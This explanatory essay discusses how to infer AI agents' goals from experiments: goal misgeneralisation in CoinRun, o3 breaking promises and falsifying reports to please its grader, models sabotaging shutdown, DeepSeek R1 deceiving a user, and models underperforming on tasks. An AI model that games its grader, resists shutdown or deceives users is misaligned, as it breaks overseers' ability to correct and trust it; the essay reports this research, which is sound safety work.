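An agent must believe she can influence an outcome in order to pursue it, but the belief need not be true. A villager who does a rain dance is pursuing rain because he thinks the dance will bring it, just as a chemist can search for an element that doesn't exist. If he became convinced that dancing had no effect, he might still want rain just as much and even keep dancing for company, but he would no longer be dancing for rain.

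This suggests that a goal, unlike a desire, may require a readiness to act if the opportunity came. A goal can still go a lifetime without leading to action if something else always outweighs it. The Weather Watchers can want sunshine, but it would be strange to call sunshine their goal. It would be just as strange to say that the widow has the goal of bringing her husband back, unless she had started trying to, for example by going to séances.

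## What experiments on language-model agents show about their goals

Changing an agent's options or beliefs to find out its goals is often hard with people and impossible with the Weather Watchers. It is much easier with AI systems, because researchers can run the same program thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, to tell apart goals that had led to the same behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

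*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a program that learned to play a simple video game called CoinRun. In each level, a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a program that sought the coin would have played the same way as one that just ran to the right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

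The program showed what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It kept its skills in new surroundings but used them for something other than what its designers had rewarded.

Running to the end of the level fits two goals, reaching the wall and moving right. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall passable. The program reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so it wasn't trying to get to the wall.

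The program has two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, and its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was in view. Someone looking inside the program for its goal could easily have relied on these estimates and wrongly expected the program to stop at the wall.

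Moving right may not be a goal, since it is a rule about the program's own movements, like the mouse's rule of always going left. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues avoids this problem. A program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The program treated collecting keys, an instrumental goal, as if it were a final one.

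More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the program much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere in a level.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

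A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Many developers train their models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. A model might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

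Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run to improve its abilities. These versions had no safety training, so they differ from the public o3.

The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that presented the grader's supposed preferences as fact. These documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model may disbelieve such a claim or suspect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

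Teaching a model one new belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

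gap = (rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of single quotes if users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. Quotation marks make a good test because neither choice is better, so a difference in quality can't explain which one a model uses.

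The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for this and two other coding-style choices over 14 sets of tasks. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. In all three comparisons, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions of the model. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

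The next experiment involved something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
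| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it thought the grader rewarded finishing. An observer who saw only the 9% would have thought training had improved the model's character. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

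Unlike a devaluation test, this method changes a belief, as Alice's friend did in the poker game. It works only if the documents change the intended belief and little else. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the party each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On one point of style, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

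The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they may not hold for other models. They also don't show whether the grader's approval was the late version's final goal or a means to another, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. As with the woman's savings account, one could try to separate these possibilities by convincing the model that its grades no longer had consequences.

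The method also assumes that language models have beliefs, which some researchers dispute. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the assumption by whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its choices in new circumstances. It considers cases where the model has to act without knowing which of two states the world is in.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

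In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered less often.

These models may have valued their own survival, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown without making clear which mattered more. The researchers built a similar test and varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately did what the shutdown required, a stricter measure than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

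| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| An instruction that accepting the shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| A shutdown only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

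Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the last three conditions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. If Gemini resisted more than about 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be less than 5%.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which, according to Google DeepMind, greatly increased compliance but did not remove all resistance. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. They accept that both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference for survival, but think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

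A model that strongly wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted shutdown even after finishing the maths. None of the models did, which is good evidence against such a goal if they took the threat seriously. But the result also fits a model that wanted to stay on only to finish its work, or one that had no such aim and was unsure what the user wanted.

A commenter on the DeepMind post favoured the first of these explanations. On this view, the models worked out that being shut down would stop them finishing their task, and clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. The same reasoning underlies the claim that survival is a convergent goal. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that the results fit a narrow form of this explanation, in which a model resists because of the task it has at that moment, but saw no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The team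 member was less worried about a goal that comes from an instruction, because another instruction can override it. The commenter replied that this could still be dangerous, because models with a new goal in every conversation could each discover again that staying on is useful.

It is also unclear whether the models thought anything was at stake. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were fewer runs where it didn't comply at once, but it wondered about this in 89% of them. Another team member compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume the real challenge is to get around this. If Gemini thought it was playing a game, its perfect compliance when told it would be wiped is weak evidence of how it would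 respond to a real threat.

### Several motives at once

Aditya and Gerson varied one instruction at a time, as in the shutdown experiments, to investigate a model that seemed to have several reasons for what it did. They asked the model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

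The agent might have given the warnings because it was worried about the people under surveillance, the law or the investors, or because it thought the files implied an instruction to disclose the problem. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced the share of runs with warnings to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several of the possible reasons together reduced it to about 3%.

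Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other reasons were gone. The drop is small, but it is what one would expect from a motive in reserve, like the shopkeeper's sense of duty. Removing only one motive at a time would not have revealed it.

Whether the model gave a warning also depended on the email's recipient. It gave one in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If its goals had involved only the surveillance, it should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board. The recipient's financial stake in the company apparently mattered too.

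The model's own explanations were a poor guide to what influenced its behaviour. It gave many reasons at once, and the ethical ones, which had the largest effect, were not those it mentioned most often. In another investigation, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived its user, apparently to stay consistent with past behaviour that the researchers had made up for it. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same work, concludes that worrying behaviour can have harmless causes, such as confusion. Experimenters also can't easily tell how a change to the instructions or files affects the model's view of the situation. Removing the ethical content, for example, may also make the legal problem seem less serious.

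### Lack of ability and lack of effort

A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes by measuring how well a model could do each part of a task, then checking whether it did as well when it had to do the whole task.

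In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Measuring a 9 cm block once gives a typical error of 0.9 cm, while averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.3 cm. The researchers gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They used these to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Its goal-directedness is then

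(actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result if it used its full ability − result of random choices).

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and the model could build one of 18 cm using its full ability but builds one of 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests that this approach might deal with cases such as the stone that craves cheese. With this formula, the stone's score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, instead of the misleading zero it got from the earlier measure.

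The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run on a harder task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

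Other results also showed a gap between models' ability and their goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Goal-directedness scores ranked the models in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its ability would have allowed. Newer models are much more capable, so these results don't show how they would score.

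A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the method measures only how hard a model works at the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to be brief or to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A model that stopped after one measurement might have been pursuing a different goal effectively.

### A useless key

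A model may also fail because it has misread its surroundings, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internals can be inspected. The model received a complete text map of a small maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a preferred direction, as the CoinRun program did.

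Some of the mazes also contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model picked it up and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two paths to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

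A model choosing between the two paths at random would have picked up the key about half the time. The model seems to have had only a weak preference for the key, like the woman's slight preference for the red carriage door.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. That association might work like a habit, triggered whenever a key appears. But the instructions explained what keys and doors were, so the model might also have believed that a key could be useful. One test would be to tell the model that the key opens nothing. If it still chose the path with the key, a mistaken belief would be a less likely explanation.

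### A map and a plan inside the model

A language model produces long lists of numbers at each step, and a probe is a small program that learns to extract particular information from them. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to identify whether each square of the maze was a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position. It classified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, depending on the size of the maze. It often got the walls wrong, but it placed the goal and the model an average of less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest mazes.

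The decoded map can help explain the model's mistakes, because a bad move may be a good one on a mistaken map. On average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the better treatment similarly depended on which model the system used.

That figure probably overstates how many mistakes the map explains. In a fairly open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a bad move has a good chance of looking right on some other map. The figure was highest in the more open mazes, at 88.4%, and fell to 37.4% in those with the most walls. Overall, more of the model's moves were best in the real maze (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because their method picked a single position for the goal, while the model's information was less definite.

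Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from the model's state before the first one. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze in words and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Its predictions of long sequences were less accurate after the reasoning than before, perhaps because the model's state then mainly reflected its next move.

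Random guessing is a low standard here, because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares. The probe might also have computed a route from the map. To check this, the researchers tried larger probes. These should have been better at computing routes, but they did not consistently do better. So the model probably contained some information about moves it had not yet made.

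A record of an agent's moves can't show whether it plans ahead, because a program that looks ahead and one that only reacts to each square could take the same path. A probe might find a plan inside the model, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a probe can find information that plays no part in what a model does. The model might contain a plan and still choose its moves in some other way.

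To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a maze in which the goal or the starting square had moved. The model's choices changed only when they did this at every layer of the network at once, and only at the symbols for the maze or just before the model gave its move. Changing single layers had no effect at the places where the probes had found the map. They therefore leave it open whether the decoded map and plan help to cause the moves. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also combines probing and intervention. It compares a target sub-goal with both what can be read from a model and what the model writes after an intervention.

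A further problem with probes for goal-directedness in general is that they can only be as good as the assumptions used to label their training examples. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes work by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal states. Their examples came from systems that had learned from either rare or frequent rewards, and they assumed that rare rewards produce more goal-directed systems.

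Experiments on how models represent their graders provide better causal evidence. Højmark and colleagues describe results that Anthropic published in June 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5. Probes could distinguish situations where the model could easily cheat its grader from those where it couldn't, and this distinction grew stronger over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the behaviour. This doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval or was using what it knew about the grader for some other purpose.
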